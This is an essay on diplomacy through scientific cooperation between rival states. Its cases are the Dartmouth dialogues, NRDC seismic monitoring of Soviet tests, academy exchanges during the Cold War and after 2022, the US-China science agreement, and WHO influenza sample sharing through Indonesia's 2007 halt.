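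The other example concerns the war in Afghanistan itself, which the group added to its agenda in November 1986. Later, in Moscow, the senior Soviet diplomat Yuli Vorontsov questioned the group for about two hours about the Afghan resistance and what might happen if Soviet troops left. The American secretary of state, George Shultz, was due the next day to discuss the same war. The Americans in the group argued that the Soviet-backed Afghan government had little support, but it survived for three years after the last Soviet troops left in 1989. Saunders did not know what Vorontsov did with the conversation and did not claim that it changed Soviet policy.

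Dartmouth's full conferences lapsed after 1990. Its organisers revived them in November 2014, after the war in Ukraine had led the United States and Russia to suspend their main joint commission. The following March the participants recommended restoring the commission and creating a contact group on Islamic State. The governments did not restore the commission. In *The Value of Dialogue Between Adversaries* (2015), James Voorhees, the conference's historian, wondered what influence the contact group proposal might have had.

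### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, put American instruments in the Soviet Union to test whether a ban on nuclear tests could be verified. Talks on banning all tests had lapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Reagan administration would not resume them, partly because it said that nobody could verify a ban. It also accused the Soviet Union of probably breaking a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Mikhail Gorbachev had suspended Soviet testing in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. Thomas Cochran, an NRDC physicist, thought that the instruments would answer the objection about verification.

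Cochran presented the plan at a workshop in Moscow on 22 May 1986. Over the next six days Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences whom Gorbachev listened to, won the government's approval. On 28 May NRDC and the Academy signed an agreement to put three seismic stations around the main test site in each country. The Soviet Defence Ministry and the ministry that built nuclear weapons both opposed agreements with the United States on monitoring tests, according to the Russian history *The Soviet-American Project on Monitoring Underground Nuclear Tests* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018).

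NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks, and the first station began operating at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan on 9 July. By the end of August there were three stations, all within about 200 kilometres of the test site. They first used portable surface instruments. The Soviets then drilled boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep, where wind and traffic cause less noise, and American teams installed high-frequency seismometers in them in early 1987.

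The stations could help with the 150-kiloton dispute because rock weakens seismic waves by different amounts in different places. Analysts estimate an explosion's yield from its magnitude, which rises by roughly 0.75 for every tenfold increase in yield. Suppose the hotter rock under Nevada lowers magnitudes there by 0.3 compared with Kazakhstan. An analyst who applies the Nevada scale to a Soviet test will overestimate its yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, and mistake a legal test of 100 kilotons for an illegal one of 250. The US government knew the yields of its own tests, so recording them in Kazakhstan showed how much strength the waves lost on the way. Cochran (1987), in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, reported that the early data fitted Soviet compliance. Several American seismologists had already reached that view from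 distant recordings, and the project supported their case.

A total ban was harder to verify because a country could muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a large cavity. In an American experiment in 1966, this weakened the low-frequency signal by a factor of about 60, but high-frequency waves are weakened less. In September 1987 the joint team set off three chemical explosions near the Soviet test site, two of 10 tons and one of 20, to imitate muffled one-kiloton nuclear tests. All three stations recorded strong high-frequency signals. Waves from a distant earthquake arrived just before one of the blasts, and the two signals were easy to tell apart. Physics Today's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data* (1987) quotes Charles Archambeau, who directed the project's seismic research, as concluding that stations could detect such a test across more than three million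 square kilometres.

Both governments obstructed the work. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it made the team switch the stations off before each test, and a military official flew in to seal the equipment. Getting the crews back to restart it took so long that by April the stations had been off for about half the time. The order had the odd benefit of giving the Americans official notice of Soviet tests.

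The American objections were mostly about visas. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, criticised the project in public, and the administration would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed Nevada sites only if they first watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, an American method that measures yield from the speed at which the shock wave crushes a cable buried near the bomb. Officials wanted Moscow to accept CORRTEX before they would ratify the 1974 treaty. The method works poorly below about 75 kilotons, so it was of little use for policing a total ban, and the Soviet government refused to send the seismologists to Nevada on those terms. The seismologists got seven days in the United States and, while in California, chose the Nevada sites from slides, rock samples and maps. But the administration had approved the export of the equipment in little more than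 a week, and NRDC mentioned "quiet encouragement" from inside the government in its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). Soviet scientists did their first fieldwork in Nevada in April 1988.

The evidence is stronger for some of the project's political effects than for others. NRDC said the project helped persuade the House of Representatives to vote in August 1986 to stop funding all but the smallest tests, though Congress dropped the measure that autumn. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to negotiate on testing in stages, with a complete ban as the final goal. *Physics Today* said only that the project may have contributed to that agreement.

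The stations' influence is easier to trace. Under a second agreement, in June 1987, the partners planned five stations more than 1,000 kilometres from the test site, with permission to record Soviet tests. From 1988 a research programme with US government funding took over the network. When the two governments finished the verification rules for the 1974 treaty in 1990, they named three Soviet stations for measuring yields. *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* (Cochran, 1990) lists them as Arti, Obninsk and Novosibirsk. The first two came from the NRDC agreement.

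NRDC had wanted a total ban, but the project did not bring one about in those years. Cochran complained that the Reagan administration used the long argument over yield measurement to delay a ban. He quoted Frank Gaffney, a former defence official, who had written in 1988 that such discussions made demands for a ban easier to resist. The project had shown that verification was feasible, but some officials who had raised verification as an objection did not want a ban anyway.

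### How evaluators look for influence

Researchers call the movement of ideas from a dialogue into official talks or policy "transfer". *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy*, a Clingendael Institute paper by Dalia Dassa Kaye, divides it into three stages. Participants come to see the problem differently, then other people at home adopt the participants' ideas, and finally officials turn those ideas into policy. Evidence is easiest to find for the first stage, since evaluators can ask the participants.

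Most studies of these dialogues rely on asking the people involved. Çuhadar, a political scientist in Turkey, worked from a list of 79 projects between Israelis and Palestinians from 1992 to 2004, interviewed many of the organisers and held focus groups with 40 practitioners. This is a good way to learn how organisers tried to spread their ideas, but they have reason to remember successes and often cannot see what officials did next. Çuhadar's narrower study, *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy* (2009), compares what four Israeli-Palestinian projects, on water and on Jerusalem, each contributed to the negotiations.

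Track II dialogues have had uneven results. A 2012 study by Gültekin Punsmann and Çuhadar Gürkaynak covered 64 Turkish-Armenian programmes, and AVİM, a think tank in Ankara, reads it as showing that the programmes failed to affect policy. In *Bridging Divides* (2013), a Princeton workshop report on the Middle East, Allen, Badr and colleagues judged that dialogues on Iran could support official talks but that those on Syria, Bahrain and Lebanon had limited influence. In *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (2023), Paffenholz and Hashem found some effective transfer to official peacemaking in the wars in Yemen and Syria, along with many obstacles.

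Track II's influence is hard to trace partly because the meetings are private, and officials who adopt an idea have good reason not to mention that it came from a conversation with the other side. The choice of participants is another reason. Saunders told Spencer that virtually everyone who developed Gorbachev's "new political thinking" on foreign policy had taken part in Dartmouth or a similar dialogue. This is weaker evidence of influence than it sounds, because the Soviet state sent its leading experts on America to these meetings, and Gorbachev would probably have drawn on the same people if Dartmouth had never existed. Many of them also attended Pugwash or the academies' security committees, so nobody can say which conversation mattered.

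Better evidence would be a record of what participants thought before and after a dialogue, or an official document that reproduces a detail from it, as the 1990 protocol did with the stations. Both are rare. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, complains in *Theories of Change for Track 2 Diplomacy* that organisers talk of "building trust" without explaining how trust would change policy.

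### The price of being close to power

Dartmouth had access to senior American officials. Alexander Haig, Reagan's first secretary of state, suggested points for the American participants to raise in 1981, and Voorhees credits Shultz with using what Dartmouth had learned about Soviet attitudes in 1984. Critics often say Track II dialogues lack such access, which is a fair criticism of many, including perhaps most of the Turkish-Armenian ones.

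Critics also complain that the same people attend every time. Stewart went to 120 of the first 148 Dartmouth sessions, according to the publisher of *Breaking Barriers in United States-Russia Relations*. Defenders reply that people who know each other can start where the last meeting stopped, and the Soviet change of mind over Afghanistan and SALT II took two or three years of meetings with largely the same people. But members of a stable group can persuade one another while their standing at home fades, and a new government may feel no obligation to listen to them.

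*Resolution P20/42* gives some support to the charge of capture, which critics also made against Pugwash. The Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee used the resolution, on 9 July 1986, to endorse the seismic project and to order an interview in *Pravda* and a television report publicising it. But the Central Committee could not dictate what the seismometers recorded, and American seismologists took the data home and checked them, a safeguard missing from dialogues that produce only a joint statement. The American government also tried to use the project, by making visas depend on attendance at its CORRTEX demonstration.

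Access to a government is hard to combine with independence from it. Velikhov's closeness to Gorbachev got the seismic agreement approved in six days, but the Soviet state could later order the stations switched off. In February 1987 Velikhov invited experts from the American weapons laboratories to a Moscow workshop on measuring yields, and none came. Those scientists could have taken its conclusions directly to the American government, but they worked for that government. NRDC had no such access, and the administration could delay its guests but could not order it to stop. Dartmouth lost its best-placed Soviet member, Primakov, as he rose in Soviet politics. He was due at the regional conflicts group's meeting in New York in December 1988, but Gorbachev's staff sent him to London instead, and he never attended again.

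Governments can also punish participants who speak out on other matters. The Russian biologist Masha Vorontsova said, in Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, that about 5,000 scientists who signed a letter against the 2022 invasion of Ukraine ended up on an unofficial blacklist. Organisers who want a Track II channel to last therefore have some reason to include both influential people and people whom a government cannot easily silence. An authoritarian state may have few of the latter, and the seismic project managed without any on its Soviet side.

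## Academy exchanges: counted visits and partial suspension

The Americans and Soviets who met at Dartmouth could stop whenever they liked, but from 1959 the two countries' academies of sciences had a signed agreement to exchange a set number of scientists from each side. The Soviet academy was a state body that ran many of the country's best laboratories. The US National Academy of Sciences is a private society of elected scientists that advises the government, but its exchange visitors needed visas, and the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, paid for the American side. In 1980 the American academy stopped one part of the exchange in protest and continued the rest, an unusually clear case of partial suspension.

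### The agreements of 1958 and 1959

On 27 January 1958, fourteen months after Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on cultural, technical and educational exchanges. It covered film, ballet and farming as well as science. Amramina and Pilipenko note that it specified the length of trips, the size of some delegations and even the cities they could visit. At Soviet request, it left the two countries' academies of sciences to work out their own programme.

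The academies' presidents, Detlev Bronk and Alexander Nesmeyanov, signed that programme on 9 July 1959. The National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), a history by the American academy's research arm, reprints the text. Over two years, each academy would send about 20 prominent scientists to lecture, at least half of them academy members. Others would go for a month to observe research or for up to a year to conduct it. Each side would send six people on long stays, for a total of 32 months. The Americans wanted to study solar physics and conditioned reflexes, while the Soviets chose subjects such as information theory and polymers.

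The sending academy named its visitors at least three months ahead and listed their subjects, dates and the institutions they hoped to see. The receiving academy could accept or refuse them, and the agreement had no procedure for contesting a refusal. The sender paid the fare to the other country, and the host paid for lodging, medical care, domestic travel and research materials, so neither academy needed much of the other's currency. The agreement lasted two years, after which the academies would "discuss the question" of another period. They signed ten more two-year agreements between 1961 and 1979.

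This made the exchange reciprocal, with visits counted on each side, and partly separate from the governments' general exchange agreement. The 1964 renewal was still an annex to that agreement, according to Physics Today's *Soviet‐American exchanges* (1964).

The exchanges faced their first political test in May 1960, when the U-2 incident led the Communist Party to suspend its approval of visits already arranged. Amramina (2021), in *A Common Language of the Earth*, a dissertation based on both academies' archives, repeats a story that Nesmeyanov asked the party's head of science what to do. The official advised him to receive the Americans anyway and said his department would turn a blind eye. Amramina warns that the Russian book containing this story cites no source for the quotation.

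Counting visits also made it easy for each government to answer one refusal with another. In 1961 the State Department denied visas to eight Soviet scientists who were due at conferences on semiconductors, carbon and very low temperatures, because the Soviet Union had closed some areas to American visitors. In 1964 the US Atomic Energy Commission turned away a Soviet student of nuclear energy because Moscow had refused Americans in the same field. These disputes were about access, the purpose of the exchange, so a narrow remit would not have prevented them. According to the National Research Council, Washington also practised issue linkage, often withholding approval of the technical exchanges Moscow wanted in order to get the cultural exchanges it wanted.

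### How many scientists went

Amramina's figures for visits under the academies' agreement come from Soviet academy records.

| Period | Soviet scientists to the US | American scientists to the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 28 | 18 |
| 1963 | 22 | 23 |
| 1968–69 (two years) | 11 | 12 |

Few visits took place under the exchange in the two years covered by the last row, but by then most scientists travelled outside it. In those years the Soviet academy counted 369 Soviet visits to the United States and 1,102 American visits to the Soviet Union for congresses, lectures, research and tourism, including visits by scholars in the humanities.

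Longer stays became common in the late 1960s, and the academies measured the exchange in person-months, where one person-month is one person staying for one month. The exchange reached 167 person-months a year in each direction in the mid-1970s and fell to 50 in the early 1980s. The National Research Council attributes the drop to budget cuts at the National Science Foundation.

Political relations did affect the numbers, but Byrnes (1976), in *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975*, found that the numbers tended to lag "about two years behind political developments". This finding covers all the programmes under the governments' agreements, including students, orchestras and sports teams, so it does not show how quickly the academies' visits responded. Relations were at their best in 1962 and 1963, but the most Americans went in 1964 and 1965. Détente began in 1969 and the February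 1970 agreement raised the quotas, but the American total in 1971 was the second-lowest since the programmes began, and a large increase came only in 1973.

A likely reason is that each agreement fixed the numbers two years ahead, and visits took months to arrange. Scientists therefore kept travelling under quotas agreed before relations worsened, and they still had to wait for places after relations improved. Byrnes concluded that the exchanges reflected the state of relations and did little to change it.

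### Afghanistan and Sakharov

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December 1979. On 22 January 1980 the police in Moscow arrested Andrei Sakharov, and the government exiled him without trial to Gorky, a city closed to Westerners. Sakharov had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and had become the country's best-known campaigner for human rights.

He was also a foreign associate of the American academy, which had been threatening a response for years. In September 1973, during a Soviet press campaign against Sakharov, the academy's president, Philip Handler, cabled his Soviet counterpart that harassing or detaining him would have "severe effects" on relations between the two countries' scientists. Handler later thought the warning had given Sakharov some protection.

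Handler was in China, negotiating an exchange with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, when he heard of the exile. In The Christian Science Monitor's *US scientist says exile will hurt US-Soviet flow* he called it "an act of deliberate bad will". On 29 January two congressmen proposed a one-year halt to official and nonessential visits by Soviet scientists. Two days later Handler testified at a hearing. The US Congress's transcript, *The Helsinki Forum and East-West Scientific Exchange* (1980), gives the fullest account of what the US academy was trying to do.

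Handler told the committee that the academy would defer joint seminars and leave individual visits to each scientist's conscience. An American about to leave for the Soviet Union had asked Handler what he would do, and Handler had answered that he would not go. But he did not want the government to order scientists to travel or to stay home, because he thought a refusal would mean more to the Soviets if it came from the scientists themselves. He also wanted to keep the framework of the exchange so that the academies could one day "turn the system back on again".

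The Hamburg Scientific Forum, a meeting of 35 countries on scientific cooperation, opened on 18 February. Some scientists had urged a boycott, but Handler led the American delegation to confront the Soviets over Sakharov in front of the other delegations. Nature's *Hamburg forum a success* (1980) reported that the final statement called respect for human rights a foundation of better cooperation but did not mention Sakharov.

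That month the academy's council voted 10 to 3 to suspend all joint symposia, seminars, workshops and new initiatives with the Soviet academy for six months. Nature reported that some who voted against the suspension were thought to want something tougher, such as a year's suspension. The first meeting affected was a conference on lasers at the University of Arizona, whose organisers had invited 20 Americans and 15 Soviets. The council let individual visits continue, leaving the decision to each visitor's conscience. In a telegram to the Soviet academy, the council's acting chairman, Saunders Mac Lane, said the policy reflected the strong views of many American scientists and hoped that circumstances would soon allow the full programme to resume. The council also said that it saw no long-term benefit in adjusting exchanges to every political event, and that it was acting after repeated requests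 from members.

The workshops were the most visible part of the programme, so cancelling them showed the Soviet academy and the American public that the council was angry. Meanwhile, a geologist's five-month visit to Leningrad went ahead almost unnoticed. The council deliberately based the suspension on the treatment of a scientist, which scientists could plausibly call their own business, although Handler considered the invasion of Afghanistan much more important.

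The suspension did not get Sakharov released. The council extended it several times, and it lasted until 1985. By then the council had concluded that its contacts with the Soviet academy were too weak to help anyone. It restored the full programme while Sakharov was still in Gorky, and Mikhail Gorbachev let him return to Moscow in December 1986.

Individual visits were still allowed, and scientists from both sides kept travelling and working, though at a much lower level. The National Research Council attributed the fall to budget cuts, but the government was cutting money for most joint science with the Soviet Union at the time, partly to punish Moscow.

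The governments' own exchange agreement fared worse. It was due for renewal in 1980, and Washington let it expire because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev revived it at their Geneva summit in November 1985. Reagan also let agreements on science and technology, space and energy lapse after Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981. These details come from *U.S.-Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow* (1986), a policy paper by a critic of the exchanges, which also states that the academy cancelled its whole programme in 1980, though the academy's records show otherwise.

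### A committee on arms control

The council exempted one new initiative from its freeze. In September 1979, three months before the invasion, Handler and the president of the Soviet academy, Anatoly Alexandrov, had tentatively agreed to set up a joint group on arms control. In May 1980, while the workshops were suspended, the American academy created its half, the Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC). Marvin Goldberger, the president of the California Institute of Technology, led the 16-member committee.

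The Americans proposed talks in Moscow that June, and again when Soviet academicians visited the United States in August. Part of the Soviet academy's letter asking the party for permission survives in the CPSU Central Committee's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (1980). In it, the academy reported that Thomas Malone, the American academy's foreign secretary, believed such talks would help restore the meetings the Americans had broken off, and that CISAC's members wanted to send recommendations to their governments without much publicity. On 16 December 1980 the party's Secretariat approved preliminary talks in Moscow the following month. It told the academy to clear the delegation's members and instructions with the party's science department and the foreign ministry, then submit them for approval.

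The Soviet members of this channel were therefore much less free than the Americans. But the Soviet leadership could not easily treat the talks as an insult to avenge, since it had approved them itself, and the American council could present them as too important to stop. The two groups held an exploratory meeting in June 1981 and their first full meeting in January 1982, a month after Poland declared martial law. By 2004 they had met about 30 times. The National Research Council describes the talks as closed meetings on technical questions and gives hardly any detail of what the members said, so it is hard to tell how much the talks influenced policy.

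CISAC began meeting in 1988 with the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control, which belonged to a disarmament association, not the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The two governments had no regular talks on nuclear weapons at the time, so in China's case the committee filled a gap rather than working around a freeze. In 2008 the two groups published a glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms in English and Chinese. It was a modest product, but a shared glossary can help specialists notice when they are using the same word for different things, which they can otherwise miss through years of argument.

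### Joint work in the earth sciences

The academy's suspension did not cover the environmental agreement that the two governments had signed at President Nixon's 1972 Moscow summit. Under it, American and Soviet earth scientists did fieldwork together and shared data. The agreement survived the crisis, though with less funding.

In February 1980 John Imbrie, who led the American group on past climates, asked colleagues whether they would still go to a joint meeting in Siberia that July. In *The successes and challenges of US–Soviet scientific communication*, Doel (2025) quotes one scientist who had decided to make "a small personal protest to Soviet action" and another who wanted to keep personal contacts alive. The State Department quietly offered them a way out. The US Environmental Protection Agency, which ran the American side, encouraged low-level work of clear benefit to the United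 States. Four Americans went, around the time the United States boycotted the Moscow Olympics.

Alan Hecht, who led the group after Imbrie fell ill, wrote a bad-tempered report about dirty hotels, a drunken boat crew and what he considered weak Soviet field geology. He still concluded that Soviet pollen and glacial data were vital to understanding climate change, and that the two sides should push ahead. Another American, Gilbert Peterson, spent six months in Moscow compiling Soviet pollen studies, which filled a gap in American reconstructions of the northern hemisphere's past climate.

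The strongest evidence that this work stayed productive is its usable results, such as Peterson's pollen compilation. From 1986, Soviet academy scientists ran the seismic stations in Kazakhstan with NRDC under a separate agreement. In August 1991, a Soviet weather satellite carried a NASA ozone-mapping instrument into orbit. Many American participants remember the 1980s as a golden age, but this is weaker evidence. Amramina interviewed 23 Americans and 11 Russians, and people who hated the experience were presumably less willing to talk about it.

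Some American scientists thought this continued contact was wrong even if it was productive. David Apirion, a microbiologist who spent a month in the Soviet Union in 1980, openly visited people whom the government would not let emigrate, and the police held him overnight. He later argued that Americans learned little from the Soviet system because it existed to keep secrets, and he asked whether they should sacrifice their "principles and dignity" to scientific progress. Other scientists answered that a boycott would punish Soviet colleagues who had done nothing to deserve it.

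### Did Moscow gain more?

The 1986 policy paper argued that the exchanges had given the Soviet Union access to military technology. Its examples include Sergei Gubin, a specialist from a Moscow institute that trained weapons engineers, who spent 1976 and 1977 at the University of Michigan. He studied fuel-air explosives there under a professor who advised the US Navy on them, and continued to work on such weapons after returning home. The paper also pointed out that Soviet visitors were mostly scientists and engineers, while the typical American on a long visit was a young scholar of Soviet history, politics or language. Soviet scientists also could not talk freely, because a 1983 law on workplace secrets made it a crime to give foreigners professional information without permission, punishable by up to eight years' hard labour.

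Much of this evidence comes from the exchanges universities ran through the International Research and Exchanges Board, not from the academies' programme. Amramina found that all 19 Soviet scientists on one 1961 list of visitors under the academies' agreement were natural scientists, but so were the Americans who went to the Soviet Union.

The American academy investigated the complaint twice. In 1977 a panel under Carl Kaysen of Princeton surveyed more than 100 American participants. It concluded that they had probably taught their Soviet colleagues more than they had learned, but the programme was worthwhile because it kept Americans up to date with Soviet science. The panel was not very worried about military secrets, since the visitors mostly did basic research. In 1982 a second panel, under Dale Corson of Cornell, found that a great deal of militarily useful technology had reached the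 Soviet Union, but universities and open science had supplied an insignificant part of it. It also found that the Soviets had sometimes assigned exchange visitors to collect information outside their agreed subjects.

The academy was judging its own programme, so its favourable verdict should be discounted somewhat, though its admission about spying makes it more credible. What each side gained also depended on the field. Soviet theoretical physics and mathematics were excellent, and an American physicist might gain more from a month in Moscow than a Soviet physicist gained from one in California. In computing, Soviet engineers gained far more from a month with American machines than American engineers did from a month with Soviet ones. Counting visits quickly shows whether one side is sending too few people, but not whether the two sides learned equally useful things.

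### The danger of renewal dates

Unlike a standing schedule, an agreement with an expiry date ends unless both sides decide to continue it. In 1980, Washington could let the exchange agreement lapse by not signing a new one, without giving notice or having to answer for a cancellation. Delay can also do damage. Byrnes records that the Soviet draft for the 1968 agreement arrived about eight months late, after the period it covered had begun, and that the agreement then cut most of the programmes.

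In January 1988 the American and Soviet academies replaced a two-year agreement with a nearly identical five-year one, according to Mervis's *U.S. Academy Encouraged By New Pact With Soviets*. The longer term made a crisis less likely to coincide with a renewal, though longer agreements can still come up for renewal during a crisis, as the US-China Science and Technology Agreement did.

Deng Xiaoping and President Carter signed that agreement in January 1979, weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. It sets general terms for matters such as intellectual property but does not itself fund research. Government agencies sign more specific agreements under it. The two governments renewed it about every five years, usually with little public attention, and the 2018 renewal expired on 27 August 2023.

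By then relations were very bad. An American fighter had shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, and that June a group of House Republicans urged the State Department to let the agreement expire. They pointed out that American and Chinese weather agencies had flown research balloons together under it in 2018. Two Stanford physicists, Steven Kivelson and Peter Michelson, organised a letter defending the agreement, which more than 1,000 academics signed. They argued that cutting ties would hurt American research, which depends heavily on Chinese students and collaboration with Chinese scientists.

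In August 2023 the Biden administration, following neither side, extended the agreement for six months while it negotiated changes, and early in 2024 it did so again. The second extension ran out on 27 August 2024 with no successor in place. University scientists could still work together, since they had never needed the agreement to do so, but government agencies had no current framework for joint work.

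On 13 December 2024, five weeks before Donald Trump took office, the two governments signed a protocol that extended the agreement for five years and backdated it to August. The protocol covers only basic research, and the State Department stressed that it would not help develop critical or emerging technologies, among which the US government counts AI. It also added rules on researcher safety and two-way data sharing. Republican critics in Congress had wanted the administration to leave the decision to the next president.

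The agreement is now set to run until August 2029. The negotiators saved it by narrowing it, which left critics less to gain from attacking it but also removed the subjects in which each country's science matters most to the other's security. The expiry date gave critics an occasion to demand these changes and negotiators an occasion to get them. Without an expiry date, the old agreement might have survived unchanged, or an angry government might have scrapped it entirely.

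### The Russian academy after February 2022

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The next day the Alliance of Science Organisations in Germany, whose members include the national academy, recommended freezing cooperation with Russian state institutions until further notice. In March the European federation of academies, ALLEA, suspended the membership of the Russian and Belarusian academies. The academies of the G7 countries, including the American academy, condemned the invasion and praised the Russian scientists who had spoken out against it.

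Most of these bodies made roughly the same distinction between institutions and individuals as the American council had in 1980, but it held less well this time. Doel reports that those who wanted to cut off Russian scientists won the argument, unlike in the 1970s and 1980s. Conference organisers excluded Russians, some research teams removed Russian names from joint papers, and few American scientists were willing to start projects with Russian colleagues. Others, including the former White House science adviser John Holdren, urged Western scientists not to abandon their Russian colleagues.

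Doel suggests that Western scientists now need Russian partners less. In 1980 an American had to ask a Soviet colleague for Siberian pollen records, while today's researchers can get much of their data through global networks. The cause of the rupture also differed. In 2022 Russia was attacking Ukraine, including its scientists, and many Western academies were finding places for Ukrainian colleagues. The American council's first suspension had lasted six months, after which it had to decide whether to continue. The German freeze had no end date, so it would last until someone lifted it.

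## WHO influenza sharing: a vaccine every country needs

Western academies froze their ties with Russia in 2022, but Russian flu scientists still sit on the same expert panel as Americans and Chinese. The panel belongs to the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System, a network of laboratories that the World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates. The network recommends the formula for a vaccine that goes out of date every year or two, and no country sees enough of the virus at home to choose the formula well on its own. This makes the formula the clearest case of a shared product. The network's worst breakdown began when Indonesia, which was supplying some of the most important viruses, concluded that it would get hardly any of the vaccine.

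### From a swab to a vaccine

1. A clinic swabs a patient with flu and sends the sample to a national influenza centre. There are about 150 of these laboratories, in some 130 countries.
2. The national centre identifies the virus and ships a selection of samples to one of seven collaborating centres, which are in Atlanta, Memphis, London, Melbourne, Tokyo, Beijing and Koltsovo in Siberia. WHO pays for many of the shipments.
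3. The collaborating centre reads the virus's genes and tests whether antibodies to the current vaccine still recognise it.
4. Experts from the centres meet every February to choose strains for the northern hemisphere's next winter, and every September for the southern hemisphere's. WHO publishes their choice the same week.
5. Laboratories in the network prepare "candidate vaccine viruses", versions that grow well in eggs or cell cultures, and regulators' laboratories supply the materials for measuring a dose. Manufacturers then make the vaccine. In its training material for laboratories, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) allows six to eight months for production, approval and distribution.

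The test in the third step works because flu viruses make red blood cells clump together. Researchers infect a ferret with a known virus, take its blood serum, and dilute the serum until it no longer stops another virus from causing clumps. A score of 320 means that the serum still worked at one part in 320. WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026) gives the scores behind the choice made that February. Serum against a virus from Croatia, then in the northern vaccine, scored 320 against that virus. It scored below 40, a more than eightfold drop, against a virus that a Tasmanian laboratory had collected in December 2025. Serum against a 2025 virus from Darwin scored 320 against the Tasmanian virus.

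The Tasmanian virus belonged to a new group, subclade K, which researchers had first reported in October, after manufacturers had finished that winter's vaccine. CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service at the University of Minnesota, reports in *WHO updates all 3 viral strains* that in Canada the vaccine still cut the risk of subclade K illness serious enough for a doctor's visit by 37 percent. In February the panel replaced all three strains in the vaccine, choosing the Darwin virus as one of the replacements.

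### What a country loses by leaving

Flu is always spreading somewhere, and the strain that dominates one country's winter has often circulated elsewhere for months. A country that tested only its own patients might first see a new variant in November, when that winter's vaccine was already in pharmacies.

A country that leaves the network can still use the strains WHO recommends, because WHO publishes them and countries need not have sent samples to use them. Outsiders can likewise use anything else that partners publish openly, including the international reports on AI safety. But a country that leaves the flu network loses its say in choosing the strains, early information about viruses from abroad, and perhaps the physical viruses that vaccine makers start from. Until a pandemic starts, these losses mostly affect specialists.

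Several laboratories in the network do the same work, so the others can cover for one that drops out. This protects the vaccine, but it also means a government that leaves does less visible damage to others and to itself.

Laboratories have reasons to share besides the vaccine. The law review study *Open Science in Influenza* examines how the network has kept producing valuable information without relying on patents. It attributes much of this to the ordinary rewards of science, since public money pays for the work and laboratories earn standing by contributing good data. These rewards give scientists a reason to keep sharing when their government would rather they did not, although customs can still hold a shipment.

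### The Cold War record

WHO set up the network in 1952, when neither the Soviet Union nor the People's Republic of China took part in WHO. The Soviet Union and its allies had announced in 1949 that they were leaving. WHO's constitution has no procedure for withdrawal, so WHO listed them as inactive members, and they came back in the mid-1950s. Taiwan's government held China's seat until 1972.

China's absence delayed vaccine makers by about two months in 1957. A new flu virus began spreading in southern China in February, and Chinese scientists isolated it that spring, but WHO heard of the epidemic only around the start of May, after it had reached Hong Kong and Singapore. Better surveillance could not have prevented the pandemic that followed, which killed more than a million people.

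Later the Soviet Union did share viruses, as the names of vaccine strains show, since each name includes the place where the virus was collected. In November 1977 Soviet officials reported outbreaks of a flu subtype that had disappeared twenty years earlier. Western laboratories received the virus, and the American flu vaccine the following autumn included a strain called A/USSR/90/77. In late 1983 the Soviet Union walked out of the nuclear missile talks in Geneva, weeks after shooting down a South Korean airliner. The vaccine for the winter of 1984 contained B/USSR/100/83, which Soviet scientists had collected in 1983. China joined the network in the early 1980s, and a virus collected in Beijing in 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square killings, was in vaccines by 1991.

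A name on a vaccine shows that at least one good sample got through, but not how many didn't. *Navigating the policy landscape*, a 2026 review of the rules on sharing pathogens, notes that laboratories exchanged relatively few samples in the network's early years. Accounts of the later disputes often overstate how freely everyone shared before them. Rourke's chapter, *Restricting Access to Pathogen Samples and Epidemiological Data*, covers what its subtitle calls the "not-so-brief history" of "viral sovereignty", a state's claim to own the viruses found on its territory. Laboratories shared samples out of habit, and no treaty required it, so a government that objected could end the sharing without breaking any law.

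### Indonesia stops sending samples

In July 2005 Indonesia reported its first human case of H5N1, a bird flu that rarely infects people but kills most of those it infects. Indonesia soon had more cases than any other country.

| Year | Human H5N1 cases in Indonesia | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 20 | 13 |
| 2006 | 55 | 45 |
| 2007 | 42 | 37 |
| 2008 | 24 | 20 |

By WHO's count, Indonesia had nearly half of the world's human H5N1 cases in both 2006 and 2007. If the virus evolved to spread easily between people, Indonesia was a likely place for it to happen, so scientists everywhere wanted virus samples from there.

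Late in 2006 the Indonesian government learned that an Australian company had made an experimental vaccine from a virus that Indonesia had given to WHO. WHO then acknowledged that others had applied for patents on modified versions of shared H5N1 viruses without the consent of the countries that supplied them. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) sets out the complaint that poor countries gave their viruses away and companies in rich countries turned them into products that the poor countries could not afford.

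Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 samples. In early February 2007 its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, signed a preliminary agreement with the American company Baxter to cooperate on a vaccine. WHO and Indonesia issued a joint statement later that month, and in March the United States and Japan agreed to give six developing countries, including Indonesia, $18 million towards making their own vaccines, but neither step restarted sharing. After a meeting in Jakarta in March, Supari announced that sharing would resume. Indonesia sent a few samples in May and small batches at long intervals over the next year.

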